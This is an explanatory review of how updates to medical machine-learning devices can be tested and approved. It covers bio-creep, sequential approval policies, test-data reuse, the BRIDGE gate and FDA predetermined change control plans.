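A vendor can test every new version of a model before releasing it and still end up, after a few years, with one that is much worse than the original. This can happen even if every test result is correct, because the usual test allows a small loss of performance with each update, and these losses add up.

The tolerance is reasonable because results vary by chance, and no test of practical size can prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one. A *non-inferiority test* checks that any loss is smaller than a chosen margin. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied what happens when a developer runs such tests repeatedly. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper did not specify which tests a change authorised in advance would have to pass.

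### How acceptable updates add up

Feng and her co-authors call an update acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than a set margin and at least one of them rises. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and both measures start at 0.85. The first update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125. The second lowers specificity by 0.025 and raises sensitivity by 0.0125, and later updates keep alternating.

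| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8500 | 0.8500 |
| After 1 update | 0.8250 | 0.8625 |
| After 2 updates | 0.8375 | 0.8375 |
| After 3 updates | 0.8125 | 0.8500 |
| After 4 updates | 0.8250 | 0.8250 |
| After 20 updates | 0.7250 | 0.7250 |

Each version is acceptable when compared with the one before it, but both measures fall by 0.0125 with every two updates. The original model misses 150 of every 1,000 patients who deteriorate, and the version after 20 updates misses 275.

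Statisticians call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where it can occur if each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one that passed. Feng and colleagues think the risk is greater for software because developers can change it quickly. A developer acting in good faith might still propose slightly worse versions, either because it wants a simpler model that needs fewer inputs or because it repeatedly overfits its training data. Some drug and device makers have also changed products mainly for commercial reasons, for example because competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

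If a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates and a developer submits 20 harmful updates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the test results are independent.

### Five approval policies

The simplest policies are to approve every update and to approve none. A regulator could also require each candidate to be acceptable compared with the first version, or with the latest one. The strictest policy requires each candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limits the errors made over the whole series.

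That limit applies to *bad approvals*, meaning approvals of a version that is not acceptable compared with one or more earlier approved versions. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points could not exceed 0.2. Testing a candidate at the 1% error level uses 0.01 of this allowance until the test drops out of the window. If the developer submits 15 candidates and divides the allowance evenly, each gets an error level of about 1.3%, compared with the usual 5%. If the window never ended, none of the allowance would become available again, and approvals would eventually stop.

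Comparing a candidate with many earlier versions does not use extra error budget. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. An unacceptable candidate can win approval only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the error level of a single test. The tests use only data collected after the developer proposed the candidate, so the developer cannot have trained the candidate on that data.

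Feng and colleagues simulated these policies with different kinds of developer. The table gives sensitivity, and specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Steady decline, final | Ups and downs, final | Growing data, average | Large gains, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every update | No better than chance | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Test against the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
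| Test against the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Test against all approved versions, with a budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |

In the steady-decline scenario, the developer kept proposing versions like those in the worked example. Testing each one against the latest version let through about nine updates in 200 rounds, and sensitivity fell by 0.07. The strictest policy let through about one update, and sensitivity fell by 0.01.

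Testing against the first version also stopped the decline, but it failed when the candidates first improved and then alternately worsened and improved. Once the model was well above its starting point, a candidate could be much worse than the version in use and still pass. This policy approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds and finished at 0.749. In this scenario, testing against the latest version did slightly better than the strictest policy because it used a more lenient error level and the developer was not exploiting the margin.

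The strictest policy's disadvantage was greatest when the updates were good. In the third simulation, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset. All the policies that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 0.95, but the strictest took longer to reach it, so its average sensitivity over the period was 0.825, compared with 0.922 for approving everything. In the fourth, each candidate was four percentage points better than the version in use on both measures, and the strictest policy again had the lowest average of those that allowed updates. The paper's text describes a gap of about 4% between the final models in this simulation, but its table shows almost none, so the lower average came from improving later.

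One variant increases the developer's budget whenever a version proves clearly better than the previous best. This raised the average in the fourth simulation only from 0.753 to 0.757. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

The error guarantees assume a stable population, which is an awkward limitation because a changing population is one of the main reasons to update a model. In one further simulation, the performance of the old and new models rose and fell at opposite times, so a candidate that was worse on average sometimes looked better. Under the strictest policy, sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 without updates. The guarantee held when the models' performance rose and fell together.

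### Allowing the software to abstain

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) designed a policy for changing populations that lets the software abstain from making a prediction. Each abstention carries a fixed penalty, on the same scale as the penalty for prediction errors. On a ward, the abstention penalty might represent the extra risk when a nurse has to assess a patient without a risk estimate.

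The policy runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving every update to always abstaining, and gives each a weight. After every batch of outcomes, it multiplies each weight by

e^(−λ × loss)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The loss is the strategy's average penalty on that batch, including any cost of abstaining, and λ sets how quickly the policy reacts. In the simulations λ averaged 1.6. At that setting, a strategy with a loss of 0.3 gives up about 27% of its weight relative to one with a loss of 0.1. If every available version starts to perform badly, weight moves to abstaining.

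Feng proved that the expected average loss stays below the loss from abstaining plus a margin, provided the population changes by no more than a known amount at each step. This holds even if the population changes in response to the model. But the guarantee is loose. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss from abstaining, so the average loss could have been up to 1.6 times the loss from making no predictions.

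Feng's policy did better in four simulations than the guarantee required. No fixed strategy was best in all four. Repeated testing did well in stable populations but badly when the population shifted after each approval. A version of the policy that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in each one.

A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 on about ten years of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Feng's policy kept the average loss at about 0.08, while simply approving every quarterly retraining achieved 0.075. The database shifts its dates at random to protect privacy, which probably hid some of the drift. Feng also tested the policy on Yelp reviews, where the dates are exact and the drift was clearer. Repeated testing did best there, and Feng's policy did nearly as well.

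A hospital might find the policy hard to use. It abstains at random, not on the patients whose risk is hardest to judge, so one patient could get a risk estimate and another with identical readings could get none. It also blends the predictions of several fixed, testable versions in changing proportions, so a patient's score may come from a new blend.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers usually try many changes and submit only the best. Suppose a developer tests 100 variants of a model on the same 400 patients, and every variant has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is two percentage points. If the variants' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 85%, which overstates that variant's accuracy by five points. This *selection bias* is usually smaller in practice because variants of one model tend to make similar errors, but it can grow with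 the number of variants.

Developers can avoid this problem by testing the chosen variant on patients whose data were not used to choose it. But labelled cases are expensive, so developers are tempted to use the same test set for one update after another. Even if they learn only whether each update passed, they can adjust the next one and gradually overfit to the test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) adapts a method from clinical trials that represents the planned tests as points in a graph, connected by arrows. Each test gets a share of the permitted error, and when a test succeeds, its share moves along the arrows to other tests. In experiments, the adapted procedures protected against overfitting to the test set and approved more of the acceptable updates than existing methods did.

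*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026), a preprint from October, goes further and uses the same labelled records both to choose an update and to judge it. Its gate normally uses 630 records to train the models and another 1,800 to decide on an update. The 173 candidate updates differ in their thresholds and in how they combine the predictions of up to three models.

The gate splits the 1,800 records into three groups of 600. It picks the best candidate on two groups, scores that candidate on the third, and repeats this until each group has been used once for scoring. The main measure of gain is weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The gate then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times to see how much the gain could vary by chance. The update passes only if the gain exceeds 0.005 in at least 95% of the resamples. If it passes, the gate chooses a candidate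 again using all 1,800 records, so the version that goes into use may differ from those it scored.

Sunaryono compared the gate with a simple rule that accepts the best candidate whenever it beats the current model on the 1,800 records. A *false improvement* is an accepted update that performs no better than the current model on separate reference data.

| Data | Decisions | Simple rule: accepted | Simple rule: false | BRIDGE: accepted | BRIDGE: false |
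|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 1,100 | 1,064 | 203 (19.1%) | 284 | 3 (1.1%) |
| 12 clinical tasks | 2,400 | 2,266 | 453 (20.0%) | 1,199 | 0 |

BRIDGE also rejected many good updates. For every 100 decisions on the new datasets, the simple rule accepted about 60 updates that really gained more than 0.005, and BRIDGE accepted 25. On the clinical tasks, the figures were 62 and 50. A developer using BRIDGE would therefore have missed more than half of the worthwhile updates on the new datasets and a fifth on the clinical tasks.

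Allowing for chance reduced false improvements more than separating the choice from the judgement did. On the new datasets, resampling alone cut false improvements from 19.1% to 7.0%, and separation alone cut them to 10.8%. With both resampling and the 0.005 margin in place, adding separation lowered the rate from 2.7% to 1.1%, though that difference could have been luck. Separation seemed to matter more when there were more candidates. On another 11 datasets with 11,249 candidates each, it lowered the rate from 9.2% to 3.4%.

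A plain held-out test was about as reliable as BRIDGE but accepted about half as many updates. When Sunaryono reserved a third of the 1,800 records for one final test, only two of the 153 accepted updates on the new datasets were false improvements.

The clinical result has several weaknesses. The 12 tasks come from only six sources, and all 453 false improvements came from two American health surveys. When Sunaryono treated each source as a single observation, the difference between the rules was not statistically significant. The study was retrospective, and it reused the same tasks with a different main measure after an earlier run had failed one of its preset criteria.

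The choice of measure also had a large effect. The clinical figures use net benefit, which here counted one true case as worth four false alarms. This weighting corresponds to alerting at a risk of 20%, but the original models used a threshold of 50%, so part of the gain came from correcting an unsuitable threshold. The updates BRIDGE accepted raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 true cases and 197 false alarms. The gate had almost nothing to prevent when the measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because only 0.3% of the updates that the simple rule accepted were false improvements.

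BRIDGE tests each update separately. Because it requires a gain, it allows less bio-creep than a test that permits a loss, but only on the measure the developer chose, so sensitivity could still fall while F1 rose. False improvements can also accumulate. If each accepted update independently had a 1.1% chance of being a false improvement, 20 accepted updates would have about a 20% chance of including at least one. Sunaryono leaves a guarantee for a whole series to future work.

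### A better model or an easier test

Using fresh test data for each version avoids overfitting to one test set, but a new version may then score higher only because the new patients are easier to classify. Burgon and colleagues propose three measurements that separate changes in the model from changes in the data. In what follows, S(M, D) is the score of model M on test set D, and version *n* and test set *n* are the newest.

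learning = S(Mₙ, Dₙ) − S(Mₙ₋₁, Dₙ)

potential = S(Mₙ₋₁, Dₙ₋₁) − S(Mₙ₋₁, Dₙ)

retention = Σᵥ W(*n* − 1 − *v*) × S(Mₙ, Dᵥ), for *v* from 0 to *n* − 1

*Learning* compares the new and old models on the new data. *Potential* is how far the old model's score drops when the data change, and so how much an update might recover. *Retention* is the weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets. The weights W shrink by a factor of e^(−0.5) for each step back in time and add up to 1, so with three earlier test sets they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, starting with the most recent.

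The change in the ordinary score from one version to the next equals learning minus potential. In a toy example, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is 0 and potential is −0.2, so the test became easier. If the old model still scores 0.6, learning is 0.2 and potential is 0, so the whole gain comes from the update.

Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on a chest X-ray classifier that went through four updates. They defined populations by image collection and type of X-ray equipment. Each version had 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. The researchers ran each experiment 25 times and scored the classifier by AUROC.

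In the first experiment, one population gradually replaced another. Potential was highest when the second population first appeared, learning closely followed potential, and both performance and retention stayed fairly stable. In the second experiment, the data changed in the same way, but the researchers froze all but the last layer of the network after its initial training. Performance then fell with successive updates. Retention was stable but learning never reached potential, which showed that the model was failing to adapt to the new patients rather than forgetting the old ones.

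The third experiment moved through three populations more quickly. Performance peaked at the second update, when potential was lowest, so the peak came more from easier data than from a better model. Performance dipped at the third update, when a harder population arrived, but learning and retention rose. A regulator who saw only the performance scores might have approved of the second update and worried about the third.

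These measurements help to explain a result but do not set a pass mark. The learning measurement compares each version only with the previous one, so it could be slightly negative at every update without any single value causing alarm. The retention measurement would be more likely to show a long decline, or the forgetting that can follow training on a new hospital's scans, as long as the developer keeps the old test sets.

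### Certifying a range of safe weights

A developer could avoid testing each update for lost performance by working out beforehand which weight values are safe. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a permitted range for each weight. The model's error on its original task stays below a set limit for any combination of values within these ranges. If a weight of 0.30 has a permitted range of 0.25 to 0.38 and retraining would move it to 0.50, the software sets it to 0.38. Elastic weight consolidation would penalise the move to 0.50 but not rule it out.

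To check a set of ranges, the method works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value each signal could take. For example, if a weight can range from 0.25 to 0.38 and its input is 5, its contribution must lie between 1.25 and 1.90. These calculations give an upper limit on the error. An optimiser widens the ranges as far as it can while keeping that limit acceptable.

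The guarantee does not depend on the new training data or the training method, so it would hold even if an attacker had poisoned the data. It also prevents bio-creep on the original task, because every update must meet the same fixed limit. But the developer estimates the error from a sample, so the test must allow for chance. Under one standard formula, certifying a true error of no more than 10% with 95% confidence requires a worst-case error of at most about 6.1% in a sample of 1,000 test cases, or 8.8% in a sample of 10,000.

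Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech and multilingual reviews. In one test, a small network learned to recognise two more digits at a time, and the method was competitive with approaches that offer no guarantee. For the photographs, they trained the whole network on the first task but only its final layer on later ones.

The calculated limits become looser as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, the permitted ranges in the early layers can become so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen, which restricts what the model can learn. If the developer certifies each new task separately, each weight must stay within the ranges for all of them, which leaves it less room to change as tasks are added. The certificate covers only performance on the population the developer sampled. It does not show that an update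 improves the model for new patients, or that the old limit still holds for the original hospital once its patients have changed.

### The need for reliable labels

All of these methods need cases with known outcomes, and strict testing needs many. Suppose two versions of the deterioration model disagree on 10% of the patients who deteriorate. With a margin of 0.05, a test at the 5% error level needs about 250 patients who deteriorate to have an 80% chance of passing an equally sensitive version. At the 1.3% level from the error budget, it needs about 375. If 5% of patients deteriorate, the hospital must know the outcomes of about 5,000 patients for the first test and 7,500 for the second.

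Existing incident reports cannot supply this information, so someone has to collect the outcomes deliberately. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after it reaches the market, explains that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual declines in performance because they are not reportable events.

Some outcomes also take a long time to observe. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developer, GRAIL, was checking its results against diagnoses made within 30 months. If GRAIL released a new version every quarter, it would release ten more versions before it had complete outcomes for the first. Doctors also disagree about some diagnoses, and not every patient gets a diagnosis.

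Even outcomes that are recorded promptly and completely can mislead if the model has already influenced them. If an alert saves a patient, a candidate that would have given that patient a low risk score looks more accurate than the version that raised the alert, and a test using those records could approve the worse model.

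## Why regulators approve fixed versions

Nearly all the medical AI that regulators have authorised is locked, so they have rarely had to judge a long series of updates. In the United States, models are locked partly because of a law that Congress wrote in 1976 with physical products in mind, and partly because of safety arguments that would apply under any law. Makers also have their own reasons for not changing a model.

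### One review of one version

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay much the same in use. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices fall into the middle one. Their makers usually need 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness.

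The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, counts 1,614 entries in the version of 4 September 2026. IntuitionLabs also breaks them down by route:

| Route | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a separate study of the list up to the end of 2025. The study found the same 510(k) share, with 1,376 of 1,430 devices. The list is growing quickly, with 42 decisions from 1995 to 2015 and 335 from 2025 alone.

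A maker can change a cleared device without a new submission if the change is minor. The FDA's 2019 paper lists three kinds of software change that may need one: changes that create or alter a risk of significant harm, changes to the safeguards against such harm, and changes that significantly affect clinical functions or performance. The FDA expected that many changes to AI products would involve retraining or a new architecture and would therefore need review.

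This rule works well when each change is a distinct event. Suppose the deterioration model adjusts itself after each of 100 patients a day. Its maker would have to judge 36,500 changes a year. Almost all would be too small to matter on their own, but after a year the model could be very different from the one the FDA cleared. The maker could instead compare the current model with the cleared one every month, but by the time a comparison revealed a significant change, patients would already have received scores from the changed model.

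Continuous learning would also complicate later 510(k) applications, because other makers can cite a cleared device as the precedent for their own. If that device had kept learning, they would need to know whether to match the version the FDA cleared or the one hospitals now use.

Congress created an exception in 2022 by letting makers have certain planned changes authorised in advance, under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

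### Evidence about one version

A test result describes the version of the model that researchers tested. If the weights change, a hospital can't rely on that result until someone shows that the new version performs as well as the old one.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine, was involved in several deaths in the 1980s. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) attributes the deaths to the maker's reuse of software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. Although the software did not learn in use, its good record on the old machine was poor evidence that it was safe on the new one.

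The FDA used similar reasoning in April 2026, when it refused a petition from the developer Harrison.ai to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA replied that clearance for one device does not show that the maker's methods will suit the next. It noted that it had put on hold the application for every device it cleared under one product code over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from makers that already had a similar product on the market.

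This is good evidence that review catches problems that experienced makers miss. However, it concerns new products, and a retrained version of an existing product may be less likely to have such problems.

The argument from evidence is weaker when there is little evidence about the original version. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three to trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials. The researchers found the registrations through links in FDA summaries, so they may have missed some, and the FDA may hold evidence it does not publish.

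For most devices, a change would mainly call into question accuracy measurements made on stored cases. A maker with enough labelled cases could repeat those measurements fairly quickly for a new version. A trial that followed patients for two years would take much longer to repeat, so locking preserves more valuable evidence for the few devices that have been through one.

Regulators need evidence, so they cannot approve untested changes, but they can approve new versions that have been tested. The need for evidence excludes continuous learning only if regulators insist on testing every set of weights. They could instead approve the learning rule, using evidence about all the models it might produce. Feng and colleagues proved a guarantee for Bayesian updating that comes closest to such evidence, but it is useful only for models with a few adjustable parameters.

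### Tracing faults and assigning responsibility

Suppose a patient with a risk score of 12% collapses, and the hospital wants to know why there was no alert. If the model is locked or versioned, the vendor can run the patient's readings through the same version and get 12% again. The weights of a continuously learning model have changed since then, so the same readings might give 16%.

The vendor could solve this problem by saving the weights after every update. A copy of an imaging network with 25 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes, so at 100 patients a day the copies would fill about 3.7 terabytes a year, which is affordable. The vendor could also save every case and repeat the training, but it would need to keep the cases in order. Kim points out that nonlinear models, which include neural networks, are very sensitive to the order of their training data.

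If a continuously learning model developed a fault, the cause would be hard to find, because the fault might have built up over thousands of small adjustments, each reasonable on its own. A new version of a locked model has a release date and a known set of changes, so investigators can compare it with the previous version.

Locking also helps other hospitals when one hospital finds a fault. If version 4 of a product misses a certain kind of tumour at one hospital, it will probably miss it elsewhere, and the maker can recall version 4. If each hospital's copy has learned from its own patients, the maker has to investigate each copy separately. This matters because recalls are fairly common. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis that linked 6% of 950 AI devices to recalls, with nearly half of the recalls coming within a year of clearance.

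Legal responsibility may be clearer with a fixed version, for the same reasons. When a fixed version harms a patient, a court can ask whether the maker tested it properly and whether the hospital used it as instructed. If the model has been learning from the hospital's records, the maker can blame the hospital's data, and the hospital can blame the maker for designing a product that learned from bad data. Saved weights would help settle the dispute, and a contract could assign responsibility in advance, so this is an argument against unrecorded change rather than against all learning. A cautious maker may still prefer a locked model because it leaves less to dispute.

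### A product that stays the same

Doctors learn from experience when to trust a tool. A radiologist might notice that a product often mistakes old scars for tumours and begin to ignore its alerts near scars. If an update corrects the fault, that habit could lead the radiologist to dismiss a real tumour. Even a well-tested improvement can cause this problem, which is a reason to change a product rarely and to tell users when it changes.

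Users can't be relied on to notice the changes. The exemption petition claimed that radiologists would readily detect changes that affected safety, and the FDA disagreed. According to Carey, the agency said that nobody may know a patient's true condition until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. After a suspicious mammogram, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the software was right.

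Even with perfect follow-up, one doctor would see too few cases to reliably notice a drop in the software's performance. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, and 30 of the women have cancer. If an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the software will catch about 24 of the cancers instead of 27. The radiologist could easily attribute the difference to chance.

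Frequent changes can also protect a product from comparison with its rivals, as Feng and colleagues noted. An independent study might take two years, and if the product has changed eight times by then, the maker can dismiss the results as out of date. Approving only fixed versions does not prevent this, because a maker could release a new one every three months. A regulator could require makers to keep old versions available so that researchers could run them and the new ones on the same cases, as Larsen and colleagues did with two versions of Transpara.

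Keeping products unchanged does not guarantee that anyone will compare them. Abulibdeh and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications from registered trials for only 12 devices.

Of the reasons here, only the needs of users and the difficulty of comparison therefore count against changes that a maker has tested, recorded and announced. They are reasons to make fewer changes, but they don't justify a permanent ban. A hospital whose model has become badly calibrated would probably accept some retraining of its staff in return for better predictions.

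### Why makers leave models locked

A maker may leave a model locked even when an update would help patients, because review takes time. IntuitionLabs reports that the median AI device cleared in 2025 waited 142 days between submission and clearance. At that pace, a maker that needed clearance for every update, and waited for each decision before submitting the next, could release only two or three a year. Each submission also costs money and requires labelled cases, and asking to improve a product may suggest that something is wrong with the one on sale.

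Updating a model can bring little commercial reward. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value young healthcare AI companies much more for obtaining FDA clearance than for showing that their products benefit patients. A company in that position has more reason to seek clearance for a second product than to keep the first one accurate.

Unclear rules have also discouraged makers from trying continuous learning. The FDA said in 2019 that its proposed approach might need new legal powers. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, in which it again asked how to regulate products that may keep changing. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the discussion paper does not cover how makers should define the requirements behind their pass marks when a device gives varied outputs and may adjust continuously. Lenz also notes that under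 the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

Kim adds a technical reason, which is that no existing combination of model and training method can achieve "true continuous learning". This claim is too strong for simple risk models, which researchers have updated one patient at a time on stored records. It is more reasonable for large imaging networks, which are still prone to catastrophic forgetting.

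### Whether any authorised device keeps learning

There is no public evidence that the FDA has authorised a device that updates its own weights between patients and uses the new weights on later ones. Devices that adapt to a single patient are a different case, because what they learn does not affect anyone else's results.

The sources that address whether authorised medical AI is locked agree that it generally is, but none is conclusive. The FDA said in 2019 that the AI software it had authorised was "typically" locked. Kim says that all current medical AI models are locked, but cites an article from 2021. *AEGIS*, from October 2026, says that marketed devices are "generally" locked after authorisation.

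The FDA's public records cannot rule out an exception. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that carries the list, describes it as not comprehensive. The FDA finds the devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, which leave out most of what a maker may submit. A device could be missing from the list, or its summary might omit whether the model learns in use. The list also would not show a minor change a maker made without a new submission.

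Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the agency did not appear to have done so. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers obtain clearance, says that UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, uses a large language model. It describes UpDoc as a conversational system built around a fixed medical protocol, so the two sources may define a generative AI device differently.

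A continuously learning device would raise so many questions about testing and later changes that it would probably have attracted attention. Probably none exists, but the public summaries cannot prove this.

### A similar line in aviation

Aviation regulators have made a similar distinction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 that covers offline learning, in which training ends before approval. EASA left online learning, in which a model keeps training in operation, for later work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Both agencies have started with fixed models, which engineers can gather evidence about before an aircraft flies with them.

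### The case for watching performance instead

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should worry less about planning future changes to a model and more about whether it is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly. They want regulators to concentrate on continuous monitoring and risk assessment.

Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes their warning that either small, unnoticed updates or new types of data can cause "large and costly mistakes", and they are not asking regulators to let models learn unchecked. Locking a model prevents only the mistakes caused by updates. The records of locked models, such as the VA's Care Assessment Needs score, support their warning about new types of data.

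Regulators want similar patients to be treated similarly. A model that updates after every patient may give identical readings different scores, which can be a reason to prefer a fixed version.

Monitoring also has to work well enough to replace some of the checks before release, and the FDA doubts that it does. The FDA cited the limits of monitoring after release among its reasons for refusing the radiology exemption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. *AEGIS* reports that Babic and others later reviewed 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023 and judged the FDA's surveillance "insufficient" for assessing safety and effectiveness. A regulator could reasonably want better monitoring before relaxing premarket review, but without it, locked devices can also lose accuracy unnoticed.

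The FDA has recently become more open to relying on monitoring, at least for generative AI. In an August 2026 paper, it asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the device's output. Innolitics supports the trade because a premarket study covers only one version and one test population, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The change would also save Innolitics' clients money before launch. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

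### The case against calling AI a device

Kim also thinks the current framework suits AI badly, but worries that the FDA does too little before release. Kim argues that the FDA made one mistake in the late 1980s, when it began to treat some medical software as a device, and another when it treated machine learning models as software.

Programmers write ordinary software step by step to do a particular job, so reviewers can check whether the code handles its inputs correctly. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from training, and reviewers have no simple way to tell whether it is even using the most important inputs. Kim compares judging AI by software standards to judging a drug by the safety of its capsule.

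Kim considers 510(k) clearance especially unsuitable because it relies on similarity to an earlier device. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next when makers justify each one by comparison with the last. This resembles bio-creep, but it occurs across different products instead of versions of one product.

Kim's possible remedies include reforming the device rules, regulating medical AI as a drug, and creating a new FDA centre for it. None of these would obviously make continuous learning easier. Drug regulators, too, approve a particular formula, and a maker that changes it significantly needs further review. Kim distrusts the FDA's move towards checking products after release, because the agency has a poor record of monitoring them and acting in time. Babic and colleagues would push the FDA towards such checks.

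The FDA has conceded part of Kim's case. In a 2019 paper, it said that the traditional approach to regulating devices was not designed for technologies that adapt. But it still regulates AI products as devices, according to their medical purpose. It also put on hold every application under one product code, which suggests that 510(k) review can be demanding, at least for that kind of product.

Policymakers and interest groups still disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the legal changes it needed to oversee AI devices. Congress has since asked the FDA whether it needs more authority to monitor these devices after release, but some groups consider its existing powers sufficient.

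The radiology exemption may not be settled either, since the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists another official notice on the subject in September. In its April refusal, the FDA recommended that makers use PCCPs to achieve some of what the petition sought.

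## Updates approved in advance: predetermined change control plans

A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets a maker get permission for an update before building it. The maker submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later release any change that the plan describes and that passes the plan's tests, without asking again.

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in its 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials pointed out that the section covers all devices, including those without software. Under the section, if an earlier device has changed under a plan, a later 510(k) applicant must compare its device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. An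 updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023, finalised it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It still recommends the same three parts for a plan. The guidance is advisory, but a maker must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it.

### The three parts of a plan

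If the vendor of the ward deterioration model wants to retrain it every year, it lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the new version should reach in the *description of modifications*. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the vendor can test. "Retrain on recent patients, with the same inputs, to reduce false alarms" might qualify, but "improve the model" would not.

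The FDA's examples of suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting data from a new brand of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The intended use has to stay the same.

The *modification protocol* sets out how the vendor will make and test each change. It covers four matters:

- **Data:** where new cases will come from, how the vendor will establish the true outcomes, and how it will keep test cases away from the developers.
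- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or evidence of drift.
- **Evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- **Release:** how the vendor will install the update, inform users and monitor the results. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

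The FDA does not prescribe a pass mark for updates. In one of its examples, the maker of an intensive care alarm must show that the updated version gives significantly fewer false alarms and that its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. More generally, the FDA advises makers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent previous version.

These two comparisons limit bio-creep but do not rule it out. If the deterioration model's sensitivity rose from 80% to 90%, each of the next five versions could lose two percentage points and still pass both comparisons under a five-point margin.

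If a version fails its tests, the vendor must record the failure and must not release the change. The vendor may test again if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, a computer fault corrupted the test data, but it also gives vendors an incentive to blame failures on causes outside the plan.

In the *impact assessment*, the vendor weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination. For example, retraining and a lower alert threshold might each add 50 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and nurses might cope with either change but not with both.

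### Changes outside the plan

Before using a plan, a maker needs to check whether it lists the change and whether they followed the protocol. If either answer is no, a significant change will probably need a new submission.

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary care doctors. Its plan allows new phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker can add two smartphones after testing them, but it can't switch to a heat-sensing camera, which the plan does not mention. It also can't sell a version directly to patients, because that would create risks the plan does not address.

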